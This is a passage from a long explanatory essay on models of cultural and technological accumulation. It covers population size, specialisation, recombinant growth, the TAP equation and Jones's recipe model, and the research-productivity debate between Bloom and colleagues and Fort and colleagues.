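Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Among the 40 farming and herding societies in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits, as the population hypothesis predicts. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of losing a food supply predicts toolkits better than population density does. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review by Mark Collard's group, which found that more than two-thirds of tests did not support the population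 hypothesis.

Henrich and colleagues object that these tests used the wrong population, because N in the model is the number of people who share information, which may be far larger than one band or language group. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* supports this reading. In its simulation of Central African hunter-gatherers, exchange between camps preserved complex culture even when few people lived in the region. But the argument also makes the theory hard to refute. Unless researchers measure contact separately, they can always explain a small society's complex tools by supposing that it had more contact with its neighbours.

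### Experiments with group size

In Henrich's formula, doubling the population adds 0.69b per generation, whether the population grows from 2 to 4 or from 2,000 to 4,000. Laboratory experiments with small groups can therefore test this part of the model.

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, randomly assigned 570 people to work alone, in chains or in groups on a computer task. Participants combined simple items into tools and used the tools to build virtual totem poles. The 53 pairs and 38 groups of four worked for 25 minutes and could look up one another's recipes at any time. Scores rose with group size.

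A group of four has 100 minutes of working time in total, while a pair has 50. This difference would be a flaw in a study of whether people learn better together, so the experiment included 59 people who worked alone for four 25-minute sessions. It matters less in a test of Henrich's model, in which a larger population helps because it makes more attempts.

However, a larger population does not always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people made paper planes over a series of experimental generations. Flight distance improved the most in the smaller populations. One possible reason is that people who see many planes have less time to study each one. In Henrich's terms, a larger population would then increase *a* as well as *N*, which his formula doesn't allow for.

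In their review of earlier experiments, Derex and colleagues report that culture accumulates more readily in groups that are large or only partly connected. Partly separated groups can develop different designs and combine them later, whereas people who can all see each other's work may settle on the same design.

### The burden of knowledge

In a 2009 paper on the burden of knowledge, the economist Benjamin Jones argued that modern research takes more learning as knowledge accumulates, and that inventors cope by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. (He is not the Charles Jones of the diminishing-returns model.) He found in US patent records that inventors were making their first inventions later, changing fields less often and forming larger teams.

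Jones also studied the ages at which 294 Nobel prize winners and notable inventors made their main contributions. Mesoudi reports that the peak age rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. Nobel winners received their PhDs four years later on average. Output after age 40 declined in the same way at both dates, so people lost productive years at the start of their careers without gaining any at the end. If careers lost another six years each century, a 30-year research career would disappear in about five centuries.

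The rise in age may have other causes. Universities may demand more qualifications than the work requires, and young scientists may wait longer for a laboratory of their own. A later PhD is evidence that training took longer, but not that scientists spent the extra years learning what they needed to make the discovery.

Researchers can also skip much of what came before them. An engineer can use a computer chip without knowing how to make one, and someone who enters a young field has little earlier work to learn. Even in mathematics, as Mesoudi notes, schoolchildren don't learn the Babylonian system of counting in sixties.

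Jones's age data nevertheless help distinguish the burden of knowledge from other explanations for falling research productivity. If discoveries were simply getting harder to make, we would expect output to fall at every age. Longer training would reduce output mainly among the young, which is where Jones found the shift.

### Dividing knowledge and shortening it

A society can know more than any one member can learn if its members learn different things. Suppose each person can learn 200 traits, roughly as in Mesoudi's simulation. If everyone learns the same 200, the society knows only those 200, but if ten groups each learn a different 200, it knows 2,000.

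Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, modelled this division of labour. In their model, people invent tools at a steady rate, and populations lose established tools by chance. A tool is less likely to be lost if more people know it, but more likely to be lost if they have many other tools to remember. In a population where everyone learns the same things, the number of tools therefore grows more and more slowly as the population grows. Doubling the population from 10,000 to 20,000 people raises the number of tools only from 6,630 to 7,850.

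Splitting the population into guilds, each with its own tools, reduces what any one person has to remember. A population of 1,000 keeps about 2,850 tools undivided and about 3,540 with ten guilds. Splitting a very small population does harm because too few people know each tool.

The best number of guilds is 4 for a population of 1,000 and 10 for a population of 2,500, which is 250 people per guild in both cases. If this ratio also held for larger populations, the number of tools would grow in proportion to the number of people. A society's knowledge could then grow without limit as long as its population kept growing, even if each member knew very little. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* describes a possible feedback loop in which more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people.

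Ben-Oren and colleagues found in records of 953 populations that larger societies tend to have more specialised crafts. This fits the model, but it doesn't show that specialisation increased what those societies knew.

Dividing the work helps more with what Borg and colleagues call wide culture, in which techniques don't depend on one another, than with tall culture, in which each step builds on earlier ones. If an advance requires one person to understand 300 successive steps, ten people who each understand 200 can't simply add up their knowledge. They can pass results to one another without explaining every step, but somebody still has to see how the results fit together.

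People can also make old knowledge quicker to learn. A general theory can replace a long list of separate results, and better notation can make a difficult calculation routine. Suppose that each generation adds material that takes a year to learn, and that each later generation cuts the time needed to learn all older material by 10%. The total time needed to learn everything is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which never exceeds 10 years, so knowledge could grow forever and still be learnable within a lifetime.

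This escape works only if the time needed to learn each old result can shrink towards zero, which Mesoudi's simulation rules out by setting a minimum. Anything a person has to understand probably does take some minimum time to learn. Once that minimum is reached, students could save more time only by leaving things out and relying on other people or records for them.

Teaching and writing also raise the ceiling by reducing errors. Derex and colleagues report that teaching and language made accumulation more likely in experiments. In Henrich's model, if a written manual reduced a/b for a craft from 9 to 7, the number of learners needed to sustain the craft would fall from about 4,550 to about 616.

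### What specialisation puts at risk

Division of labour lets a society know more, but it can also make the society lose more in a crisis. Ben-Oren and colleagues simulated a disaster or migration that reduced a population from 1,000 people to 200. The population without guilds fell from about 2,850 tools to 850, keeping 30%. The population with ten guilds fell from about 3,540 to 170, keeping 5%, because each guild now had only 20 members.

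The contrast was greater when each population began at a size suited to its number of guilds. An undivided population that fell from 300 people to 200 kept 68% of its tools, while one with ten guilds that fell from 2,500 to 200 kept 1%. The first lost 100 people and the second lost 2,300, so much of this difference comes from the number of people lost rather than from specialisation.

A changing environment can reverse the advantage of specialisation even if nobody dies. In another simulation, the environment switched between two states, and 90% of the tools invented in one state were useful only there. Unused tools were ten times as likely to disappear as tools in use. The undivided population of 1,000 averaged about 2,150 tools, while the population with ten guilds averaged about 1,700.

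Ben-Oren and colleagues suggest this may help explain the end of the Norse settlement in Greenland. Norse farmers arrived in AD 986, numbered several thousand at most, and disappeared near the end of the fifteenth century. They had more specialised occupations than the Inuit, and their contact with other Norse populations had weakened. There are many other explanations, and the model doesn't test any of them.

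The simulation may understate losses because every guild keeps its share of the survivors, whereas a real disaster might cost a society all of its healers or boatbuilders at once. But the simulation also leaves out written records and learning between guilds, either of which would help survivors recover a lost craft.

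## Does combining old ideas guarantee a supply of new ones?

A society that can store and teach everything it knows still needs a source of new ideas. On an optimistic view, old ideas are that source. Any two might combine into a third, which people can then combine with others, so each discovery increases the number of possible combinations. Knowledge could then grow exponentially, or faster.

In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) started from historical records in which the numbers of poems, musical works and scientific discoveries rise exponentially. They modelled creativity and cultural transmission and concluded that exponential growth requires people to become more creative as they acquire more culture, because transmission alone cannot produce it.

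Suppose that musicians write 100 new songs a year, however many songs already exist. If people forget 2% of all songs each year, the repertoire levels off at 5,000, where losses equal gains. If they never forget any, it grows linearly, by 100 songs a year. But if every 100 existing songs instead inspire three new ones a year, and people forget 2%, the repertoire grows exponentially, at 1% a year.

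As in the diminishing-returns model, a growing population could produce the same records without any such feedback, so growth in the number of works is weak evidence that culture makes people more creative, unless output per person also rises.

### Combinations of combinations

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a mechanism for the feedback in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compares research to plant breeding, in which a station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. He also cites Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison combined thousands of materials with the rest of his apparatus until one worked, and the finished bulb then became a component of desk lamps and headlights.

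*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives an example with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. In this example, 1% of pairs yield a useful new idea. The table continues the process, counting only pairs that nobody has tried before and rounding down.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
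| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

The stock grows by 40% to 50% in each of the first three rounds, which looks like ordinary exponential growth, but it grows almost ninetyfold in the seventh. Each idea contributes more as the stock grows because it has more possible partners, whereas in the compounding model its contribution stays the same however many other ideas there are.

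The number of larger combinations grows even faster. A set of 266 ideas has about 10⁸⁰ possible combinations of all sizes, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. Headlights were not in the adjacent possible until someone had made a lamp to put in them. In a 2019 working paper, Kauffman, Koppl, Devereaux and Herriot used this idea to explain the industrial revolution. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes their model as one in which people tinker at random with what they have. Any pair of things has some chance of producing a new one, any three have a lower chance, and so on.

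The usual mathematical form is the TAP equation, named after the theory of the adjacent possible. If M is the number of things that exist now, the number at the next step is:

M + α₁·C(M, 1) + α₂·C(M, 2) + α₃·C(M, 3) + …

C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, and αᵢ is the chance that such a choice leads to something new. Suppose this chance is 1 in 100 for modifying one thing, 1 in 10,000 for combining two, 1 in a million for combining three, and so on. The terms after M then add up to 1.01^M − 1.

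If a society starts with 100 things, it has 119 after ten steps, 187 after 30 and 266 after 40. It has about 1,900 after 50 steps and about 190 million after 51. After 52, the number of things has more than 800,000 digits.

The total stays finite as long as growth happens in separate steps. If growth is continuous, the total becomes infinite at a definite date, which in this example falls between steps 46 and 47. A simpler equation, in which only pairs matter, shows how this can happen:

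dM/dt = cM²

Each time M doubles, its proportional growth rate also doubles, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes ten years, the second takes five and the third two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

No society can own infinitely many things, so something the equation leaves out must limit growth by this date. The obvious omission is the work of trying things out, since people in the model try every combination at every step without any effort.

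Income per person grew very slowly for most of the past two thousand years and then took off, which also fits the model. Kauffman and his co-authors argue that random tinkering made an industrial revolution inevitable somewhere, perhaps regardless of institutions. But income per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for about a century, whereas the TAP equation predicts that growth would keep accelerating.

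### The work of testing ideas

Weitzman's model explains a century of steady growth by including the resources that research needs. *Recombinant Growth* mainly argues that people's ability to process potential ideas into usable form ultimately limits growth more than their ability to generate them does.

Suppose that testing one pair in the table costs $1 million. The American economy of 2020, with an output of $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. It could test every pair in round 6 with less than a tenth of its output, but could not test every pair in round 7 even with all of it. From then on, adding more possible pairs does not increase the number it can test.

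Let A be the number of useful ideas and suppose that income is proportional to it, at y per idea. If society spends a share s of its income on tests that cost c each, and a share p of tests succeed, then:

dA/dt = (psy/c)·A

This is the compounding model. The explosion has become ordinary exponential growth, because research can take only a limited share of income.

The result assumes that the cost and success rate of a test stay constant. If the cost rises in proportion to A, perhaps because researchers are combining increasingly elaborate things, it offsets the benefit of a larger A, and A grows by a fixed amount each year. In Weitzman's model, growth can halt if combining ideas gets hard enough, or become infinite if it gets easier. The abundance of possible combinations doesn't determine which happens.

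### The best idea found so far

Counting ideas is also misleading because a count ignores how much each idea matters. The economist George Akerlof reportedly objected that most combinations are useless, like chicken ice cream. Even a useful idea may matter mostly as an improvement on an older one. The light bulb matters mainly because it is better than the candle, and much less because it gives people a second source of light.

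In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, only the best idea counts. Charles Jones extended the model to combinations in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). Each idea is a recipe whose quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution. A is the quality of the best recipe found so far, and K is the number of recipes people have tried.

Jones proves that, for almost any continuous distribution of recipe quality, after K recipes the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/K. After a thousand recipes, it is about one in a thousand. Records therefore become rarer at the same pace whether or not quality has an upper limit. But how much each record improves on the last depends on the shape of the distribution's upper tail, that is, how quickly recipes become scarce as quality rises.

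Kortum assumed a Pareto tail, in which the share of recipes better than x is x^(−β). The quality A of the best of K recipes then grows roughly as K^(1/β), so finding one twice as good takes 2^β times as many attempts. If L researchers each try one recipe a year, the speed of progress is proportional to L·A^(1−β). This is the diminishing-returns model with λ equal to 1, and its fishing-out parameter β measures how thin the tail is.

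Jones was uneasy about having to assume a Pareto tail, which contains far more extremely good recipes than the tails of most familiar distributions. He asked whether thinner tails could sustain exponential growth if researchers found recipes by combining ingredients. N ingredients, each either included or left out, give 2^N possible recipes.

### Ten ingredients and twenty

Suppose recipe quality follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The expected quality of the best of K recipes is then about ln K + 0.577. (The same constant appears in Henrich's formula because the best of many exponential draws follows a Gumbel distribution.) Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, and the best has an expected quality of about 7.5. Doubling the ingredients to twenty gives 1,048,576 recipes and nearly doubles the expected quality of the best, to about 14.4.

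If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best is K/(K + 1). This is 0.999 with ten ingredients and 0.999999 with twenty, so adding more ingredients can improve it very little.

The table adds three other distributions. Its last column gives the long-run growth of the best recipe if the number of ingredients grows at a constant percentage rate, g.

| Distribution of quality | Best with 10 ingredients | Best with 20 | Long-run growth of the best |
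|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto (β = 2) | 57 | 1,815 | Faster and faster |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 7.5 | 14.4 | g |
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 3.2 | 4.9 | g/2 |
| Gompertz, with a very thin tail | 2.1 | 2.7 | A fixed amount per year |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | Stops at 1 |

If recipe quality has an exponential tail, better recipes become exponentially rarer, but the number of recipes grows fast enough to offset this, so growth compounds steadily.

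If recipe quality has a cap, the best recipe from N ingredients falls short of it by about 1/2^N, so each new ingredient halves the gap. A society that adds one ingredient a year therefore follows the finite-stock model, with k at about 69% a year. It never runs out of things to try, because each ingredient also doubles the number of possible recipes. People keep finding better recipes forever, but after 20 ingredients all later improvements together can add only about one part in a million.

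Compounding and mining are therefore two cases of one model, and the tail determines which one applies. Either can occur even when the supply of new combinations is endless.

Whether there is a cap depends on the measure, as with the error-prone machine in Ord's example. If we score the same recipes by 1/(1 − quality), the cap disappears and the scores have a Pareto tail with β equal to 1. Jones measures quality as productivity, so his results concern how much people can produce.

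Even with that measure settled, small differences in the assumed distribution of quality have large consequences. Jones shows that combinations produce steady exponential growth only if the distribution's tail is of intermediate thickness, as a normal distribution's is. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of quality is normal, has a thicker tail and makes growth accelerate without end. Both distributions are common in statistics, and it is not obvious which suits ideas better.

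### What keeps the ingredients coming

In Jones's model, researchers add the ingredients, and the number of ingredients grows exponentially only because the number of researchers does. If the research workforce instead stayed constant and added the same number of ingredients each year, then with an exponential tail the best recipe would improve by a fixed amount each year. It would keep improving without limit, but its percentage growth would fall towards zero.

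Incentives to invent might also fail. With an exponential tail and a mean of 1, the best recipe leads the second best by 1 on average, however many recipes people have tried. That lead is about 13% of the best recipe's value when that value is 7.5, and about 7% when it is 14.4. An inventor whose product is barely better than its rival cannot charge much more for it, so the reward for inventing shrinks. Jones notes that growth could decline in such a market even though sustained growth is technically possible, and he leaves the problem for future work.

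### Patents as a test

The two versions of the model predict different trends in patents, if each patent stands for a record, meaning a recipe that beats the previous best. The number of records per year is the number of new recipes times 1/K, the chance that each is a record. In Kortum's version, K grows at a constant percentage rate, so the number of records per year is constant. In the combinatorial version, the number rises as more researchers add ingredients.

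Kortum was trying to explain why American inventors had received about 40,000 patents in 1915, in 1950 and again in 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, but Jones reports that patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, mostly before those changes. A text-based measure of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. Academic publications have grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970.

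Jones cautiously concludes that the evidence favours the combinatorial version. However, the 1/K rule also holds when quality has a cap, so a society close to that cap would have the same boom in patents, with each worth less than the last. Patent counts may reflect how many recipes people are trying, but we can't use them to judge how good the untried ones are.

### Searching without trying everything

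Jones's model also includes the generous assumption that when researchers add an ingredient, they learn the quality of every recipe it makes possible, so each ingredient doubles the number of recipes they have evaluated. If each evaluation took time or money, the number evaluated would probably grow exponentially at best. With an exponential tail, productivity would then grow linearly, and its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero.

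Jones replies that people can discard most bad combinations at a glance. Chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining the billions of positions that a computer does. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that "sterile combinations do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor".

Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, provide some evidence that having more combinations to try does not guarantee a supply of new ideas. They simulated populations whose members started with six items and tried to make new ones by combining up to three at a time. If no combination repeats an item, six items allow 41 combinations and 50 items allow 20,875. Populations that could copy successful members but otherwise searched at random soon stopped progressing as the possibilities multiplied. Populations that also learned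 which items served similar purposes found about twice as many new items, so the others had stopped with many still to find.

Yaman and colleagues then gave 1,243 people a similar task. Some saw pictures of familiar objects, such as stones and branches, while others saw abstract symbols, but the hidden recipes were the same. People who saw symbols did no better than chance, even when they could learn from others, while those who saw familiar objects did much better.

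This suggests how culture might make people more creative, as Enquist and colleagues require. Knowledge of what things are for comes from culture and reduces the number of combinations worth trying. But the recipes in the experiment made sense to anyone who knew what stones and branches can do. Common sense may be a worse guide in quantum physics, or wherever an invention depends on a phenomenon that nobody has used before (Derex's Type II).

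The shortcut may also weaken as the number of ideas grows. In a model by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, researchers gradually lose the ability to sort through the possibilities, and progress slows but does not stop. The American patent office divides technology into more than 150,000 subclasses, which allow more than 10^45,000 combinations. People would have to rule out nearly all of these without examining them one by one.

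### When the problems change too

Recombination models mostly measure progress by what people add. Winters and Charbonneau object that this assumes open-ended growth, because a culture must keep growing as long as it gains traits faster than it loses them. Simplifying a tool, or keeping it as it is, may be a better response to a society's problems than adding to it.

*Escaping optimization traps* (Winters, 2019) describes an earlier model that included such problems explicitly. A simulated population that was very good at refining solutions to its current problem soon found a simple solution and stopped changing. It could escape this trap by moving to new problems quickly enough and reusing old solutions there, much as Gutenberg turned the wine press into a printing press.

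In Winters and Charbonneau's newer model, published in *Philosophical Transactions B* in 2026, culture and problems evolve together. One string of 0s and 1s represents a society's techniques, norms and knowledge, and a second represents its needs, problems and goals. The length of each string measures its complexity.

Effectiveness, E, is calculated by dividing the number of single-digit edits needed to turn one string into the other by the length of the longer string, then subtracting the result from 1. If the culture is 1000 and the problems are 1010, one edit is enough, so E is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

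A society's resources, R, depend on E, on the length of its problem string, S, and on the length of its culture string, C:

R = S·E − C·(1 − E)

The first term is what the society gains by solving its problems, and the second is what it loses by maintaining culture that doesn't work. In the example, R is 3 − 1 = 2. When both strings have the same length, R is positive only if E is above one half.

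Resources determine how many changes the society can try at the next step. Each attempt has an equal chance of affecting the culture or the problems, and it removes a digit, flips one or adds one. Two parameters between 0 and 1 control which changes the society adopts:

- η is the strength of selection on culture. With probability η the society adopts a change only if it raises effectiveness, and otherwise it adopts the change regardless.
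- λ does the same for changes to the problems. (It has nothing to do with the λ in the diminishing-returns model.)

Each society starts with two strings of two digits and a reserve of 100 units of resources. A run ends when the society uses up its reserve, 10,000 steps pass, or the culture string reaches 10,000 digits. Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of η and λ.

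About 98% of all runs ended because resources ran out. The most successful setting was η = 0.95 and λ = 0.80, where about 11.4% of societies lasted the full 10,000 steps. Average survival was longest when both parameters were 0.99, at about 3,060 steps, but most of those societies stayed very simple, averaging about 11 digits per string. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025), a preprint of the same study, reports identical figures. The main change in the published version is that the first string represents culture in general rather than technology alone.

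The 98% is an average over many settings, including some in which societies adopt nearly every change at random. A different range of settings would change the figure, so it does not estimate how often real societies fail. Small societies are also fragile in this model, because one wrong digit lowers effectiveness by 25 percentage points when the strings have four digits, but by only a quarter of a point when they have 400.

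Winters and Charbonneau identify three conditions for open-ended growth:

- Some randomness must keep disturbing the match between culture and problems, because a society with a perfect match has nothing left to improve. Selection must be stronger than the randomness, or the match falls apart.
- Selection must favour changes that add digits. This tends to happen because there are more possible long strings than short ones, so an addition is more likely to improve the match.
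- Resources must increase, so that the society can try enough changes to find the useful additions. This is also why growth accelerates once it is under way.

The first condition, a balance between randomness and selection, is a finding of the simulation, since the resource equation doesn't require it. But the need for an expanding set of problems follows directly from the equation. R can never exceed S, so resources can grow without limit only if the problem string does. Another assumption in the equation is that each extra digit in the string raises the maximum R by one unit, however long the string already is.

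Winters and Charbonneau acknowledge that this is a simplification, and it matters a great deal to whether culture has a ceiling. Under their equation, a society with 10,000 digits in each string and an effectiveness of 0.9 gains 9,000 units and loses 1,000, leaving a surplus of 8,000. If problems beyond the first 1,000 digits yielded nothing extra, the society would gain only 900 units and still lose 1,000. At that effectiveness, it could not support a culture of more than 9,000 digits, however many new problems it found.

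## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

If each advance costs more than the last, people must put in more and more research to keep knowledge growing at the same rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern in the American economy as a whole and in computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms. They found it almost everywhere. (This Jones is Charles Jones, who devised the diminishing-returns model.)

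### How to measure research productivity

The method rests on one equation:

growth rate of A = research productivity × research effort

Here A might be the number of transistors on a chip or the bushels of corn from an acre. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so spending on a new microscope counts as effort too. They calculate research productivity from the equation rather than observing it directly. If effort doubles and A keeps growing at the same rate, research productivity has halved by definition.

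For the economy as a whole, A is total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year. Research productivity fell by more than research effort rose because growth also slowed, to a little over half its earlier rate. If research productivity had stayed constant, as in Romer's theory, the economy would now be growing 23 times as fast as it did in the 1930s.

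These totals don't prove that any particular line of research has become harder. An economy with ten times as many kinds of product may need ten times as many researchers to improve them all at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single products, where this explanation is much less plausible.

The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. That rate barely changed between 1971 and 2014, but sustaining it took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Similarly, yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

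In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of published clinical trials. In 1985, each cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 this had fallen to just over one. For breast cancer, it fell from about 16 to less than one. Both figures had risen in the decade before 1985, however, so the easiest gains did not all come first. The measure is also bounded, because treatments cannot save more people than the disease would have killed.

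### What an estimate of β means

The fishing-out parameter, β, is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which A rises. For chips, β is 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. The table gives two more of Bloom and colleagues' estimates. Its last column shows how much more effort each doubling of A takes than the one before.

| Field | β | Effort per doubling, relative to the last |
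|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Whole economy | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Corn yields (one of two measures of effort) | 7.2 | 147 times |

Part of this variation comes from the choice of units. If engineers counted the transistors along one edge of a chip instead of over its whole area, β would be 0.4.

The estimates also depend on λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated work. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 for their main figures. If λ is one half, the 23-fold rise in effort amounts to about a 4.8-fold rise in useful work, and β for the whole economy falls from 3.1 to about 1.8.

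Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Measured by absolute gains instead, ideas for improving chips became far easier to find. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors per chip by about 3 million, so each researcher in 2014 was adding well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971. For the economy as a whole, ideas became harder to find even by this measure. A 41-fold fall in research productivity with a β of 3.1 implies that the economy's productivity rose about 3.3-fold, so the absolute gain per unit of research effort still fell by a factor of about 12. In general, absolute gains become harder to achieve only when β is above 1.

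The diminishing-returns model assumes no ceiling, whatever the value of β, and estimating β does not test that assumption. A high β is therefore not evidence that few discoveries remain. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, add that choosing a different β for each field and period will always fit the data perfectly, although the equation treats β as a constant.

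A finite stock would also produce an estimate of β. If we add research effort to the finite-stock model, research productivity is proportional to (K − A)/A, and anyone who fits the diminishing-returns equation to it will find:

apparent β = K/(K − A)

If the stock of ideas is finite, β is about 1 when people have found almost none of it, 2 when they have found half, and 10 when they have found nine-tenths. A β of 3.1 could therefore mean that people have already found about two-thirds of the stock, or that there is no limit. If there is a ceiling, β keeps rising as A grows, so detecting one takes more than a single estimate.

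The estimate for chips rules out the simplest finite-stock model over the years it covers, because β in that model is at least 1. It doesn't rule out the logistic model, in which the apparent β is A/(K − A) and equals 0.2 when A is a sixth of its ceiling, K.

### Counting patents instead

These studies measure ideas indirectly. Bloom and colleagues infer them from growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and much else. Fort and colleagues therefore ask separately how much research it takes to produce an idea and how much growth an idea produces. They measure ideas by patents, which they match to census records of private American employers from 1977 to 2021.

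R&D spending by these firms nearly tripled after inflation. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D did not fall, and by the 2010s they had risen to about 1.5 times their initial level. Citations from other firms' patents, which are a rough measure of quality, also rose per dollar. Breakthrough patents per dollar surged around the time of the personal computer and the early internet, fell back, and ended above their starting level. (A breakthrough here is a patent whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, strongly enough to put it in the top 5%.)

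Earlier studies found fewer patents per dollar partly because of which firms they covered. Fort and colleagues see the same decline among publicly listed companies, although citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose even there. Research also moved out of the industries economists usually study. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, as the share from firms in information and professional services grew.

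Average returns to R&D could hide a decline in the return on additional spending, so Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its accumulated R&D by 10% tended to get about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was about 4.6%. Firms that double their research still get less than twice as many patents, but the shortfall is smaller than it was.

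They then looked for a decline common to all firms after allowing for how much research each was doing. They ran 18 versions of this test with different measures of ideas and effort, and only two showed a clear long-term fall. Both measured ideas by the plain number of patents granted. One of them used R&D spending, the usual measure of effort, so not all the evidence is against a decline.

Firms whose stock of patents grew faster tended to have faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken either. The growth left over after allowing for patents did decline, especially after 2002. These are correlations, and a firm with good managers may both patent more and sell more.

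### Do patents measure ideas?

Some inventions never become patents because firms keep them secret. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth than patented ones, and might be getting scarcer while patents multiply. Patents also vary enormously in value, and changes in the law can alter how many a firm files. The steady relationship between patents and growth is some evidence that the average patent has not become worthless.

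Even if patents were a perfect count of ideas, a rise in patents per dollar would not contradict Bloom and colleagues, who ask how much research it takes to raise the stock of ideas by a given percentage. Suppose the stock of patented ideas has doubled, and each dollar of research now yields 1.5 times as many new ones. The percentage that each dollar adds to the stock is then only three-quarters of what it was, which corresponds to a β of about 0.4 in the diminishing-returns model. For β to be zero, patents per dollar would also have had to double.

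This makes the disagreement narrower than the two titles suggest. A β of 0.4 is much smaller than 3.1 but still positive. The remaining disagreement is about how much each idea is worth, which a count of patents cannot measure.

Fort and colleagues suggest that the leftover decline may be due to firms benefiting less than before from other firms' ideas. This raises the same problem, because the average idea would then contribute less to the economy than it used to, while remaining just as useful to its owner. Bloom and colleagues would count that as a fall in research productivity.

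The surge in breakthroughs suggests another way to reconcile the findings. A new field may yield a burst of discoveries and then become harder to work in, while basic research opens the next one. Fort and colleagues cite a similar pattern in drug research, where chemists discover fewer new functional groups (clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties) but compensate by combining known groups in new drugs. Research on an established technology can therefore have steep diminishing returns even if research as a whole does not. However, Bloom and colleagues' totals for the American economy suggest that new fields have not arrived often enough since the 1930s to offset the decline in older ones.

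### Inventions that fail to spread

Karthik Tadepalli argues in Asterisk (2025) that research is as productive as ever and that markets have become worse at using its results. Suppose plant breeders keep producing better seeds, but farmers have not heard of them or think them too risky to buy. Yields would stagnate, and anyone who measured ideas by yields would conclude that the breeders had run out of new ideas.

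The argument depends on the fact that an economy's average productivity changes when workers move between firms. If one firm produces 100 units per worker and another produces 200, and each employs half the workforce, average productivity is 150. If the better firm expands to employ 80% of workers, the average rises to 180 without any new invention. If it shrinks to 20%, the average falls to 120. Tadepalli cites Decker and colleagues, who found in American census data that firms' own productivity had grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share. He also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attribute most of a related decline to lagging firms failing to catch up with leaders.

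An early version of Fort and colleagues' study found that the average new patent's stock market value fell even as breakthroughs per dollar rose. Tadepalli takes this to mean that firms are making better technologies and earning less from them. But patent values would also fall if new products had a shrinking lead over their rivals, which Jones's model predicts when recipe quality has an exponential tail.

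Tadepalli mentions market power, regulation and weaker financing of promising firms as possible reasons why markets have changed, but does not claim to know the cause. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* argues more generally that researchers should examine explanations like these before concluding anything about ideas themselves. The explanation also affects the remedy. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that adding researchers, whether human or artificial, is the obvious answer only if Bloom and colleagues are right.

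Worse markets probably cannot account for the whole decline. Bloom and colleagues' figures begin in the 1930s, whereas the slowdown Tadepalli wants to explain began about fifty years ago. Moore's law is also hard to fit into his account, because a badly run computer market would not make it harder for engineers to put more transistors on a chip. Reallocation is also limited. In the example above, it can never raise the average above 200, so better markets could speed up growth for a time but could not sustain it without new inventions.

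### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

Some studies use citations rather than economic output. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Park, Leahey and Funk analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using an index of disruption. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes its predecessors unnecessary, so later authors cite it without citing the work it was based on. If a paper merely develops earlier work, they cite both.

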